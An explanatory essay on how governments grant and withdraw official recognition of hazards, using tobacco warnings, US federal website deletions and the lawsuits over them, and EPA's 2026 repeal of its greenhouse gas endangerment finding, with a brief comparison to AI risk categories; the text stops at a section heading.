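# How officially recognised hazards lose their status, and what would protect AI risk categories

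## What official recognition of a hazard is and what depends on it

Official recognition of a hazard is a public body's recorded statement that something can harm people. A health ministry may publish a page about lead paint, a scientific office may list asbestos as a carcinogen, a regulator may determine that a gas endangers health, a legislature may write a warning into law, or states may sign a treaty. Companies and campaigners fight over these statements because many other decisions depend on them, from how a drum of solvent is labelled to whether a court will hear a lawsuit.

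Recognition can also end. In 2025 and 2026 the US federal government withdrew or weakened its recognition of several hazards, most prominently in February 2026, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. Over roughly the same years, governments have been writing the dangers of artificial intelligence into frameworks and laws. The record of older hazards is probably the best available evidence of how long recognition of these newer ones will last.

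### Hazard and risk

In regulatory science, a hazard is something able to cause harm, however unlikely that harm is, and a risk is the chance and severity of that harm given actual exposure. Benzene in a sealed drum is a hazard, but it poses little risk until somebody opens the drum. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, publishes one of the most widely used lists of carcinogens and makes the same distinction. It defines a cancer hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk as an estimate of the probability of cancer at some level of exposure (IARC, 2019). In 2019 the agency changed the title of its series from the evaluation of "carcinogenic risks" to the identification of "carcinogenic hazards", to match the programme's purpose.

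The National Academy of Sciences' *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), written by a committee at the direction of Congress, set out four steps for getting from hazard to risk. The steps are still in use. EPA's deputy administrator, Fotouhi (2026), restated them almost unchanged to agency staff in April 2026.

- Hazard identification: deciding whether an agent causes a particular health effect at all.
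- Dose-response assessment: working out how the probability or severity of the effect changes with the amount of exposure.
- Exposure assessment: estimating how much of the agent people take in, by what route and for how long.
- Risk characterisation: combining the other three into a description of the risk to people, including how uncertain it is.

With cigarettes, the conclusion that smoke causes lung cancer is hazard identification. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*, the dose-response figures in the first Surgeon General's report put an average smoker's risk of lung cancer at nine to ten times a non-smoker's and a heavy smoker's at twenty times or more. Surveys of how many people smoke, and how much, measure exposure. EPA's 1993 estimate that secondhand smoke causes about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American non-smokers is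 a risk characterisation.

All four steps belong to risk assessment. Choosing what to do about the result is a separate activity, which the National Academy of Sciences committee called risk management. It involves weighing policy options and considering engineering, cost and politics. Official recognition mostly happens at the first step of risk assessment, and regulation happens in risk management, sometimes decades later. In a suit over hexavalent chromium, a compound that platers and welders work with, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia (the Third Circuit) noted that one federal programme had designated various forms of it as human carcinogens since 1980 and that EPA had agreed since 1984. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, did not bring in its stricter limit until 2006.

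The same gap gives critics of hazard lists their best argument. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, objects that IARC grades the strength of the evidence that an agent can cause cancer, not how likely it is to do so in real conditions. The group argues that this systematically overstates danger and that the overstatement then feeds into regulation and litigation. IARC names hazards even where the risk looks low because exposure may be slight but very widespread, and because nobody has measured it in many populations. The critics seem right that a bare list is easy to misread, but the remedy is to complete the other three steps of risk assessment. It is still true that an agent can cause cancer even if most people have little exposure to it. Fotouhi makes a milder version of the critics' argument about EPA's own toxicity values, which cover only the first two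 steps. The agency will keep those values public and add a disclaimer.

### The four levels of recognition

The kind of record that contains the statement matters as much as the wording, because the four common kinds differ in what they require anyone to do.

| Level of recognition | Typical record | What it sets in motion |
|---|---|---|
| Public information | A web page, a report, an advertising campaign | People and firms may act on it; nobody has to |
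| Advisory list or guidance | A list of carcinogens, a recommended exposure limit | A reference for other agencies, states and buyers, some of whose rules apply automatically to whatever is on the list |
| Formal finding | An agency's determination that the facts meet a test in a statute | Often a duty on the agency to regulate |
| Statute or treaty | An act of a legislature, an agreement between states | Binding duties and, in domestic law, often a right to sue over a breach |

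Tobacco smoke has been through all of them. Surgeon General Luther Terry released the report of his advisory committee on 11 January 1964, after its ten members had reviewed more than 7,000 articles. Terry had let the tobacco industry's lobby, health groups and federal agencies propose members, and had ruled out anyone who had already taken a stand on tobacco. According to CDC's *A History of the Surgeon General's Reports on Smoking and Health*, the committee concluded that smoking causes lung and laryngeal cancer in men and probably causes lung cancer in women. It called for "appropriate remedial action" without specifying any, and the report did not require cigarette makers to change anything. The report did work well as public information. The National Library of Medicine cites Gallup surveys in which the share of Americans who believed that smoking causes cancer rose from 44 percent in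 1958 to 78 percent in 1968.

Within months, in June 1964, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, formally found that selling cigarettes without a health warning was such a practice. It issued a rule requiring warnings on packs and in advertisements. Before the Commission had enforced the rule, Congress replaced it with the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965. That act and its 1969 successor put a warning on every pack, banned cigarette advertising on television and radio, and required an annual report on the health consequences of smoking.

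Putting the warning in a statute also limited it, because the 1965 act barred federal agencies and states from requiring any other health statement on the pack. Lawyers call this displacement of state law by federal law preemption. The reporting duty, however, carried over from one administration to the next. Ronald Reagan's health secretary, Richard Schweiker, sent Congress the Department of Health and Human Services' *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (1982), a volume entirely on cancer, with a letter citing both acts as the reason for sending it.

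Tobacco smoking and secondhand smoke were added to the advisory list of carcinogens only in 2000, thirty-five years after the labelling act. Congress had ordered the list in 1978, and the National Toxicology Program's *History of the Report on Carcinogens* dates the first edition to 1980. The levels of recognition differ in legal force, but a hazard does not have to gain them in order. It can have a higher level without a lower one, or lose one and keep the rest.

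In 2003, countries adopted a treaty on tobacco, the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. Its parties formally accept that science has unequivocally established that tobacco smoke causes death, disease and disability, and they agree to put warnings on at least 30 percent of the main faces of a pack. The treaty has more than 180 parties. The United States signed it in 2004 but never ratified it, so the treaty does not oblige the country to require warnings.

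### How a US agency makes or repeals a rule

A federal agency that wants to regulate follows the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 or a similar procedure in its own statute. In this process, called notice-and-comment rulemaking, the agency publishes a proposed rule and its legal authority for it, takes written public comments, usually for a month or two, and then publishes a final rule with its reasons and its answers to significant objections. People harmed by the rule can then sue, and judges will strike it down if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges check whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence and rationally connected it to its choice, not whether they would have made the same choice. Repealing a rule requires the same steps and meets the same test, as the Supreme Court held in 1983 when it rejected the Reagan administration's withdrawal of a rule on automatic seat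 belts and airbags. In 2009 the Court added that an agency changing course need not prove the new policy better than the old one, but must give a fuller explanation if it contradicts its own earlier findings of fact. Courts review only final actions. When EPA announced that it would reconsider car emission standards for model years 2022 to 2025, a coalition including states and environmental groups sued at once, but the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case because EPA had not yet taken final action.

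Arbitrary-and-capricious review is a fairly lenient test for a decision backed by a scientific record. The Report on Carcinogens lists substances as either "known" or "reasonably anticipated" to cause cancer in humans, and the health secretary moved dioxin, a by-product of burning chlorinated plastics, into the "known" category. A maker of plastic parts for heart surgery sued, joined by restaurant interests. Judges Tatel and Silberman (2001) record in *Tozzi v. U.S. Department of Health & Human Services* that one of the programme's scientific boards had voted against the change when it considered it a second time. The court still upheld the secretary's decision, deferring to the department's reading of its own criteria.

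Web pages, reports and most advisories go through none of this. Whether a court will review them depends on the consequences other laws attach to them. The health department argued that its carcinogen list was beyond review. Tatel and Silberman's court disagreed because OSHA's rules at the time required manufacturers to label every listed substance as a carcinogen, and some state rules also depended on the list.

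By contrast, EPA's 1993 report on secondhand smoke survived a lawsuit by tobacco companies and growers. In 1998 a trial judge threw out its main chapters because EPA had left the industry off an advisory committee, but an appeals court in Virginia vacated that ruling in *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA* (2002). Judge Widener wrote that the statute behind the report let EPA do research but not regulate, so the report had no legal consequences and the court had nothing to review, even though another federal agency had relied on it when banning smoking in government vehicles. Judge Freeman of the Third Circuit likewise held that the Chemours Company could not challenge EPA's 2022 health advisory for HFPO-DA, a chemical found in drinking water, because an advisory is not a final action.

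EPA won both of those cases, each time with an argument that protected a warning from the companies that disliked it. If nobody can sue an agency for issuing an advisory, then very likely nobody can sue it for withdrawing one, though neither court had to decide that.

### A listed hazard with nobody at work on it

A hazard's legal status has no effect unless someone acts on it. In September 1965 the Public Health Service set up a small unit on smoking, which became the Office on Smoking and Health at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The office prepared the Surgeon General's reports and ran the "Tips From Former Smokers" advertisements. It also sent the states more than $84 million in one year for telephone quit lines and other tobacco programmes, according to NBC DFW.

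On 1 April 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services laid off the office's staff along with thousands of other health employees. The department said it was reorganising and would merge some of its programmes into a new Administration for a Healthy America, but the merger has not happened. No official had to dispute that smoking kills in order to make the layoffs. *What federal health agency cuts mean for tobacco control*, by the anti-smoking campaign group Truth Initiative, reports that twenty state attorneys general sued in May 2025, a court issued a preliminary injunction against the layoffs in July, and the department decided in October to drop its appeal. The injunction kept people on the payroll but did not put them back to work. As of August 2026, CDC had no staff running the office, and employees whose layoffs were tied up in the litigation were on paid leave, according to *CDC's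 new director is pressed to do something about its zombie programs* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

Congress had meanwhile given CDC's tobacco programmes about $246 million for the year. Its January 2026 spending law requires the department to keep enough staff for its statutory duties, but sets no staffing number for any programme. The American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network (2026) and other health groups were still asking for full reinstatement in April. By contrast, the department has reversed most of the 229 layoff notices at the Food and Drug Administration's tobacco centre.

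How much harm the cuts have done is less clear. Truth Initiative reports that a Georgia prevention programme closed in May 2025 and that some state quit lines cut counselling to a single call, and it blames the loss of federal money. According to the ABC News report, CDC staff are still processing much of the grant money, but the research, programme evaluation and national coordination are gone. Adult cigarette smoking fell to a record low in 2025 (ABC News, *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all-time low*, 2026). Smoking had been falling for decades, so one more year of decline does not show that the office was dispensable, but it is evidence against immediate damage. Tobacco smoke remained on the carcinogen list throughout, and cigarette packs still carried the warning.

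### AI risk categories

An AI risk category is a named kind of harm from AI, such as loss of control or discrimination, that a framework or law tells people to assess. Some categories appear in voluntary guidance, like the AI framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and others in statutes. In toxicologists' terms, such a category is closer to a hazard than a risk, because it describes what could go wrong and leaves the assessor to estimate how likely it is. Loss of control does not yet have anything like the dose-response figures for cigarettes, which makes it harder to tell whether an official who removes such a category did so because of evidence or politics.

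Some removals of recognition are corrections, and a good system has to allow them. In 1964 the Surgeon General's advisory committee called smoking a habituation rather than an addiction, and a later Surgeon General was right to overturn that in 1988. The difficult question is what keeps recognition in place when the government has changed but the evidence has not.

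## Ways recognition is removed, beginning with the deletion of public information

Governments withdraw recognition of a hazard, in practice if not formally, by six routes. One is to remove the staff who work on it, as the health department did at the Office on Smoking and Health while leaving every legal statement about the dangers of tobacco in place. The routes differ in how long they take, how much the government must explain, and how easily someone can sue.

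| Removal route | What the government does | Time | Reasons required | Exposure to suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Takes down or rewrites a public statement | Hours to days | Usually none | Low: a plaintiff must show an injury from losing the page |
| Repeal of a finding | Formally rescinds an agency's determination | Months to years | A full explanation, with answers to public comments | High: a suit is almost certain |
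| New reading of the law | Argues that a statute does not give it the power or duty to act on the hazard | Months, if it needs a new rule | Legal argument, not necessarily new science | High: judges decide for themselves what the statute means |
| Change to the deciding body | Replaces, merges or dissolves the group that makes the judgment | Days to months | Few, unless a statute protects the body | Moderate |
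| Non-performance | Leaves the recognition in place and stops doing the work | Immediate | None | Moderate: easiest to challenge where a statute sets a duty or deadline |
| Exit from an agreement | Gives notice that it is leaving a treaty or international body | Often a year | Usually none | Low: US courts have mostly stayed out |

A government can remove recognition in several ways at once. EPA took about seven months to finalize the repeal of its greenhouse gas finding after proposing it, which was quick for a rule of its size. Deleting information can be faster. Ten days after the January 2025 inauguration, an official at the Department of Agriculture (USDA) told staff to take down pages about climate change. Deletion is also the easiest method for a successor to reverse, at least while somebody still has the files and the staff to update them.

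### Counting deleted and rewritten pages

The most systematic record of these deletions probably comes from the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI), a network of academics and volunteers that has tracked federal environmental websites since 2016. *Climate of Suppression* (Pacenza, Gehrke and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. EDGI or the Internet Archive saves a copy of each page every other weekday, software compares it with an earlier copy, and team members read the changes it flags. They ignore corrected typos and routine news updates. They log a change as important if it adds, removes or alters information, shifts the page's emphasis, or affects access, for example by cutting links.

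EDGI logged 371 important changes in the first 100 days of the first Trump administration and 632 in the same period of 2025. It found more changes in 2025 even though it was monitoring only 4,429 pages, down from more than 25,000 in the first term, according to Michigan Public's *Far more environmental data is being deleted in Trump's second term* (2025). Six months into the second term, it had logged 879 changes on 639 pages.

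Comparing these counts as rates (about 14 changes per 100 pages in 2025 and 1.5 in 2017) is of little use, because in 2025 EDGI mostly monitored pages that it expected to change. It chose them based on its reading of Project 2025 (a conservative plan for the new administration), what had happened in the first term, and suggestions from partner groups.

The raw totals are better evidence, because a shorter list would normally yield fewer changes, but they still depend partly on how much there was to delete. EPA's environmental justice section, which dealt with pollution in poor and minority communities, had 387 pages in January 2017 and 616 in January 2025, and EPA removed all of them by 14 February. The count also gives one altered sentence the same weight as the loss of a whole page. It has no figure for an ordinary change of party, such as 2021, so it is hard to tell how much change is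 normal.

An earlier EDGI study counted words instead of page changes and found that use of a group of climate-related terms on federal environmental websites fell by 26 percent between 2016 and 2018. Word counts can detect quiet rewording across thousands of pages. In 2025, the Federal Emergency Management Agency renamed its "Climate Resilience" page "Future Conditions", and EPA replaced "climate change" on a page for water utilities with a phrase about weather variability. Pacenza and colleagues note that the purpose and general content of such pages often stayed the same. An overall fall can also hide exceptions, such as the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's climate.gov, which used "climate change" more in 2020 than in 2016.

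EDGI's *EPA Scrubs Information About Climate Change Indicators and Impacts* records that EPA removed at least 80 pages on climate change in early December 2025, including pages on heat-related deaths, coastal flooding and children's health. EPA kept its page on the causes of climate change but deleted everything about human causes, leaving only the natural ones. A word count can miss this kind of edit, since the phrase "climate change" is still in the title. The edit is arguably worse than removing the page, because a reader who trusts what remains would get a false idea of why the planet is warming. When EPA made it, the agency's formal finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public was still in force.

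EPA had been slower than other agencies to get to this point. In 2017 it took down its whole climate website on the administration's 99th day. The Biden administration built a new one, and for the first six months of 2025 the only change to its home page was the removal of the term "climate equity". The larger removals started in July and August. EDGI's *Trump Administration Intensifies Suppression of Climate Information* points out that many of them happened while EPA was taking public comments on its proposal to repeal the greenhouse gas finding. Opponents of the proposal therefore lost some of the agency's own material on health effects while they were writing their comments, an objection EDGI raised in a formal comment. The removals hampered the comment process, though their timing does not prove that EPA intended this.

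### The reasons agencies gave

Agencies mostly explained the removals as changes in priorities. In 2017 EPA posted a notice on its climate site saying it was updating the site to reflect the priorities of President Trump and the EPA administrator, Scott Pruitt. The notice stayed up for 18 months before an error message replaced it, according to EDGI's *How Information Was Suppressed in Trump's First 100 Days*. In 2025 the environmental justice pages were removed after an executive order ended diversity and environmental justice programmes across the government. Climate.gov began redirecting visitors to another address, with a banner describing the move as a consolidation, and NOAA, which ran the site, dismissed the staff who wrote for it. The programme behind the National Climate Assessment announced a review of its operations in April, and its website went offline in July.

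The Department of Energy was unusual in challenging the science directly. It renamed its "Climate Change" page "Climate" and devoted the page to a contested report it had just published.

An incoming government has a fair claim to remove slogans, statements of policy and pages that advertise programmes it has ended. Its claim to remove pages on glaciers or heat deaths seems much weaker, because they describe conditions that do not change with an election. If EPA thought those pages were wrong, it could have corrected them and explained the correction.

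### Two health warnings

Public-health agencies have also deleted public information. In June 2024 Surgeon General Vivek Murthy issued an advisory that called firearm violence a public health crisis and noted that guns had become the leading cause of death among American children and adolescents. The health department removed the advisory from its website in March 2025, saying it was complying with the president's order on protecting gun rights.

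Murthy's advisory combined risk assessment with risk management. It reported death figures and recommended measures such as universal background checks and a ban on assault weapons for civilian use. The government that removed the advisory opposed gun control, so it had an obvious reason to withdraw the recommendations but no comparable reason to withdraw the figures.

On its page about autism and vaccines, CDC did the opposite and withdrew a reassurance. The agency used to tell parents there that studies had found no link. On 19 November 2025 it rewrote the page to call the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. No study can rule out every possible effect, so by that standard CDC could never call any product safe. Large population studies, especially of the measles,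 mumps and rubella vaccine, have found no association. The government also replaced the members of its vaccine committee that year.

Only the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" stayed, at the top of the page with an asterisk. In a note, CDC explained that it had kept the heading because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The chair, Bill Cassidy, had obtained the commitment while deciding whether to vote for Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as health secretary. The agreement protected only the heading's exact words, and the text below now contradicts them.

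### Why deletion is easy

Very few rules govern what information a federal website must contain or when an agency may change it. The Information Quality Act requires agencies to keep the information they publish accurate, but it doesn't settle either question. An earlier EDGI paper, *Visualizing Changes to US federal Environmental Agency Websites, 2016-2020*, concluded that removing critical information is often entirely legal and happens without the public noticing. An edited web page normally carries no label showing that something was removed, whereas a printed report stays on library shelves after the agency changes its mind.

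The main exception is the Paperwork Reduction Act. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order Granting TRO* (2025), a temporary restraining order, cites two duties that the Act places on agencies. They must ensure "timely and equitable access" to their public information, and they must give adequate notice before they substantially modify or terminate "significant information dissemination products". Under the health department's guidelines, these products include web pages.

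The word "significant" is open to wide interpretation. After the court had ordered health agencies to restore pages, the agencies reviewed them and reported that none was significant enough to need notice, though they promised notice for four. They argued that White House budget office guidance left the decision to them. In its *Response to Defendants Status Report* (2025), Doctors for America objected that the judge had already found the pages significant, since doctors and researchers relied on them and they helped to prevent disease outbreaks.

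The Administrative Procedure Act also allows people to challenge a deletion in court, but only if it is a final agency action. The government's *Defendants Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) argued that the health department was not issuing "orders" when it maintained its own websites. If courts fully accepted that argument, they could almost never review a deletion.

### Suits that brought pages back

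Doctors for America, a group of physicians and medical trainees, won the clearest victory. On 29 January 2025, following an executive order, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs the federal civil service, told agencies to remove public material that promoted "gender ideology". Health agencies took down many medical pages and datasets. The doctors sued on 4 February. A week later Judge John Bates ordered the agencies to restore the pages by the end of the day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management*.

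In July Bates ruled on the merits that OPM had no statutory authority for its memo, and that both the memo and the health department's follow-up directive were arbitrary and capricious. Staff had two days or less to comply. The agencies had given almost no reasons and had ignored how heavily doctors relied on material that the government had offered free for decades. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2025) cancelled the memo and the directive, and required the agencies to restore every affected page on the plaintiffs' list of 222 pages to its version of 29 January. The government did not appeal, and it filed its final compliance report on 12 December 2025.

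The victory was narrow. Law&Crime's *'Ill-conceived from the beginning'* (2025) reports that Bates ruled for the government on the one count aimed specifically at the removals, so the pages came back because the directives behind them were unlawful. The order covered only pages that the plaintiffs used. The agencies had added a disclaimer to the restored pages calling their content extremely inaccurate, and Bates held that the plaintiffs had no standing to challenge it. Healthcare Dive quotes him as writing that the government "is free to say what it wants" so long as it follows the procedures Congress has set. An agency that took a few months and wrote down its reasons could probably delete many of the same pages and win in court.

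USDA's communications office told employees to "identify and archive or unpublish any landing pages focused on climate change", according to an instruction quoted by Grist. The removed pages included advice on farming in a changing climate and information on federal loans and conservation money. An association of organic farmers in New York and two environmental groups sued on 24 February 2025. On 12 May, days before a judge was to hear their request for an injunction, USDA promised to restore the pages in about two weeks. Some were back the next day, according to Insurance Journal's *USDA Restores Some Climate-Related Webpages After Farmer Lawsuit* (2025). The pages were restored without a court ruling, so other plaintiffs gained no precedent.

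The Sierra Club and three other groups had less success with their suit over online maps of pollution, poverty and climate risk, including EPA's EJScreen. The Department of Energy reposted its tool on energy costs for low-income households in June 2025. It promised to give notice if it removed the tool again, and the groups dropped the department from the case. The other agencies kept contesting the suit, and in March 2026 Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed it for lack of standing. *Judge dismisses lawsuit over feds' climate data erasure* (Clark, 2026) reports that the groups had not shown an injury because they could still get the underlying data.

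Contreras and Bates sit on the same court, and their decisions are hard to reconcile. One of the doctors had said she could piece the missing material together from other sources, but that this left her time for fewer patients, and Bates accepted that doctors in this position could sue. The environmental groups made a similar argument about staff time. In a brief filed by Public Citizen (2025), they added that a government map has an authority in hearings and lawsuits that a reconstruction lacks. Perhaps the difference is that the doctors lost time with patients, while the groups lost time for research and advocacy. The government had also argued that outside copies and other datasets made up for what the groups had lost. If other judges accept that argument, volunteers who rescue deleted data will make the deletions harder to challenge in court.

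## The repeal of the greenhouse gas endangerment finding

To withdraw its 2009 finding on greenhouse gases, known as the endangerment finding, EPA had to complete a full rulemaking, a much slower process than taking down a web page. The rulemaking drew about 572,000 public comments and ended on 12 February 2026. EPA's stated reasons are almost entirely legal. It now contends that the Clean Air Act never gave it the power to regulate vehicle emissions of these gases on the basis of their effect on the global climate. If the courts agree, this reading of the law could be much harder to reverse than a repeal based on science.

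### The statute and the 2003 refusal

Section 202(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act says that the EPA administrator "shall by regulation prescribe" emission standards for any pollutant from new vehicles or engines that contributes to air pollution, if that pollution "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". EPA must therefore set standards if the administrator judges both that the pollution endangers public health or welfare and that new vehicles cause or contribute to it.

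Congress wrote most of this language in 1965. In 1977 it changed "endangers" to the phrase about reasonable anticipation, so that EPA would not have to wait for the harm to occur. The Act defines an air pollutant broadly, as any "air pollution agent" that enters the air, and it lists effects on climate among the effects on welfare. The Act does not define air pollution, and section 202(a) contains no delisting criteria, the conditions that EPA would have to meet before withdrawing a finding.

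In 2003, under George W. Bush, EPA refused a petition to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles. It argued that the Clean Air Act covered local air pollution and did not authorise it to address global climate change. It relied on *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), in which the Supreme Court had stopped the Food and Drug Administration from regulating tobacco, partly because Congress was unlikely to have delegated such a large decision without saying so. EPA added that even if it had the authority, regulation would be unwise because the science was still developing and the agency preferred other ways of reducing emissions.

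### Massachusetts v. EPA and the 2009 finding

Massachusetts and others sued, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled against EPA by five votes to four. *Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026), a legal analysis from Harvard Law School's environmental and energy law programme, reports that the Court had "little trouble" concluding that greenhouse gases are air pollutants and found EPA's policy objections "divorced from the statutory text". EPA could decline to act only if it determined that the gases do not contribute to climate change, or if it reasonably explained why it could not or would not decide. The Court did not say that EPA had to make an endangerment finding, which became important in 2026.

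EPA made the finding in December 2009, in two parts. The first was that six long-lived gases, including carbon dioxide and methane, endanger people by warming the planet. EPA cited illness and death from heat, worse air quality and extreme weather, damage from rising seas, and harm to farming and water supplies. The second was that American vehicles contribute to the problem, producing about 4.3 percent of the world's annual greenhouse gas emissions. EPA acknowledged that none of the health effects came from direct exposure to the gases, and that 4.3 percent was a smaller share than it would usually act on. But it reasoned that a worldwide problem would not be solved unless every contributor did its part.

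The finding obliged EPA to limit greenhouse gas emissions but set no limits itself. The first greenhouse gas standards for cars followed in 2010, and EPA later relied on the finding to regulate power plants and oil and gas facilities. The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) upheld the finding in 2012, and the Supreme Court declined to review that part of the decision. The first Trump administration weakened several of the rules that depended on the finding but left the finding in place.

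### The scientific challenge and the Climate Working Group

On the first day of his second term, President Trump ordered EPA to report on whether the finding was lawful and still applicable. The new administrator, Lee Zeldin, recommended in February 2025 that EPA reconsider it, and signed a proposal to rescind it on 29 July. Most of the proposal was legal argument. As an alternative ground for rescission, EPA proposed to find that the science did not support the 2009 conclusions, arguing that the earlier predictions had been too pessimistic and had neglected the benefits of warming.

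EPA relied for this alternative largely on a report by the Climate Working Group, five outside scientists whom the Department of Energy had recruited to criticise mainstream climate science. The department had devoted its renamed "Climate" page to this report. A group of 85 climate scientists responded that the report misrepresented the research it cited. The National Academies of Sciences sent EPA a new assessment of the evidence that greenhouse gases threaten health and welfare. According to Kranz and colleagues, these and other experts concluded that the evidence had become stronger since 2009.

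The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the group in court under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires outside advisory groups to hold open meetings, release their records and have a balanced membership. A timeline kept by Harvard EELP, where Kranz and colleagues work, shows that a federal court in Massachusetts ruled in September 2025 that the group was not exempt from the Act. On 30 January 2026 the court declared that the group had violated all three requirements, but it did not forbid EPA to use the report.

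Thirteen days later, EPA completed the repeal. It states in *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) that it does not rely on the group's work for any part of the decision. It dropped the alternative scientific finding and did not respond to the comments on it. Zeldin "continues to harbor concerns" about the 2009 science, but EPA argues that an agency with no authority over the subject has no reason to settle the scientific dispute.

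Kranz and colleagues suspect that EPA thought the scientific argument would be vulnerable in court, which seems likely. To contradict its own 2009 findings of fact, EPA would have had to explain in detail why it preferred the views of five scientists to those of the National Academies. The legal argument mostly avoids this burden, and it also means the courts probably won't decide in this case whether greenhouse gases endanger anyone.

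### Whether only local and regional pollution counts

EPA's first premise is that "air pollution" in section 202(a) means pollution that harms people "through local or regional exposure". Carbon monoxide poisons the people who breathe it, and nitrogen oxides react in sunlight to form smog. Carbon dioxide from an exhaust pipe spreads around the world and does damage by warming the planet, which involves a much longer chain of causes.

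EPA supports this reading with dictionaries from the 1960s and 1970s, which defined pollution as contamination. It also cites the pollutants Congress named in section 202, all of which do local or regional harm. When Congress wanted EPA to address the depletion of the ozone layer, a worldwide problem, it added a separate part to the Act in 1990. EPA says that "climate", in the definition of welfare, meant the usual weather of a particular region. It also argues that the 2009 reading has no natural limit, because cars also emit water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas.

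Critics reply that section 202 does not mention local or regional exposure, and that EPA lost with nearly the same argument in 2007. EPA answers that the Court interpreted only "air pollutant", which the Act defines for all its programmes, and not "air pollution". It cites *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), in which the Court held that a gas can meet the general definition without counting as a pollutant in every programme.

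EPA has found a real but narrow gap in the 2007 opinion. The Court also wrote that EPA "has the statutory authority" to regulate these gases from new vehicles, and told it to decide whether they contribute to climate change. That instruction would make little sense if climate change could not be air pollution. The 2014 case was about permits for factories and other buildings, and the Court contrasted them with vehicle standards, which it called a "modest step". The water vapour example is also weaker than it looks, because EPA could reasonably find that vehicles do not contribute to any danger from water vapour. Vapour from exhaust pipes soon falls as rain and barely changes the amount in the atmosphere.

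### Whether new American vehicles contribute enough

EPA also objects that in its 2009 finding it considered separately whether greenhouse gases from all sources worldwide endanger people and whether American vehicles add to those gases. It now says the law requires a single chain of causation, in which emissions from new American vehicles must themselves contribute enough to the danger.

It makes some fair criticisms of the 4.3 percent figure. The figure covers every vehicle on the road, although section 202(a) applies only to new ones. It compares one year's emissions with gases that have built up over a very long time. Two of the six gases in the finding do not come from vehicles. The first criticism matters less than it seems, because new vehicles stay on the road for years and eventually make up the whole fleet.

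The word "contribute" is a bigger problem for EPA. In section 111, which covers power plants and other stationary sources, Congress required that a source contribute "significantly" to dangerous pollution, but it did not put that word in section 202(a). In 2007 the Supreme Court said that, by any standard, American vehicle emissions made "a meaningful contribution" to greenhouse gas concentrations. Kranz and colleagues accuse EPA of dividing emissions into portions small enough to look unimportant. Almost any source of a global problem would fail EPA's test if the agency divided it finely enough. EPA responds that the difficulty of connecting one source to a global danger is a sign that Congress did not design section 202(a) for climate change.

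### Cost, futility and the modelled effects

EPA made the finding in 2009 and considered the cost of standards in later rules. It now says it must do both at once. It cites the next paragraph of section 202(a), which requires it to consider the cost of compliance when deciding how soon a standard takes effect. It also cites *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the agency should have considered cost before deciding that it was "appropriate and necessary" to regulate toxic emissions from power plants. Kranz and colleagues answer that section 202(a)(1) does not contain that phrase and concerns only whether emissions contribute to air pollution that endangers health or welfare.

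EPA then argues that vehicle standards are futile. It modelled what would happen if every vehicle in the United States, old or new, stopped emitting greenhouse gases. Because real standards would do much less, it also halved the effects as a rough approximation of its latest standards, from 2024.

| Scenario | Warming avoided by 2050 | Warming avoided by 2100 | Sea-level rise avoided by 2050 | Sea-level rise avoided by 2100 |
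|---|---|---|---|---|
| No greenhouse gases from any US vehicle | 0.013 °C | 0.037 °C | 0.09 cm | 1.40 cm |
| Half that effect | 0.007 °C | 0.019 °C | 0.005 cm | 0.7 cm |

The 0.005 cm that EPA printed is probably an error, since half of 0.09 is 0.045. EPA notes that measured global temperature varied by 0.14 °C between 2016 and 2025, almost four times the warming avoided by 2100 in the extreme case. It concludes that the effects are *de minimis*, the legal term for too small to matter.

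The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in 2007 and replied that agencies usually "whittle away" at massive problems over time. The Court was deciding whether the states could sue, so it did not directly rule on what an endangerment finding must consider. But in the part of the opinion about EPA's duties under section 202(a), it also rejected EPA's objection that regulating vehicles would be an inefficient, piecemeal way to deal with climate change.

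Kranz and colleagues also argue that "too insignificant to matter" is a scientific conclusion, even though EPA presents its case as a legal one. This criticism looks right. A climate model can estimate that a policy avoids 0.037 °C of warming, but whether that amount is trivial depends on how much illness, death and damage it would cause, to how many people and over how many years. EPA used temperature and sea level as proxies for these harms. In terms of the four steps of risk assessment, it characterised the risk without showing the step from exposure to harm.

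Natural variability affects how easily scientists could detect the change in temperature records. Comparing the increase with that variability does little to show whether the increase is harmful, because a lasting rise makes hot years hotter and cool years warmer too. EPA itself wrote in its 2024 vehicle rule that every ton of emissions avoided has benefits for centuries.

The futility argument also depends on the kind of climate modelling that EPA had questioned in its proposal, though EPA assumes for the purposes of the rule that the models are valid. EPA sets the small benefits against "trillions of dollars in costs", but says in a footnote that it does not rely on its own regulatory impact analysis, the formal estimate of a rule's costs and benefits.

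EPA offers futility as a separate reason to repeal the vehicle standards even if the finding survives. This is a reasonable risk-management argument for changing the standards, since governments should not impose large costs for tiny gains. But it is not evidence against the finding, because a person could consistently believe that the standards cost too much for what they achieve and that greenhouse gases are dangerous.

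### Whether Congress spoke clearly enough

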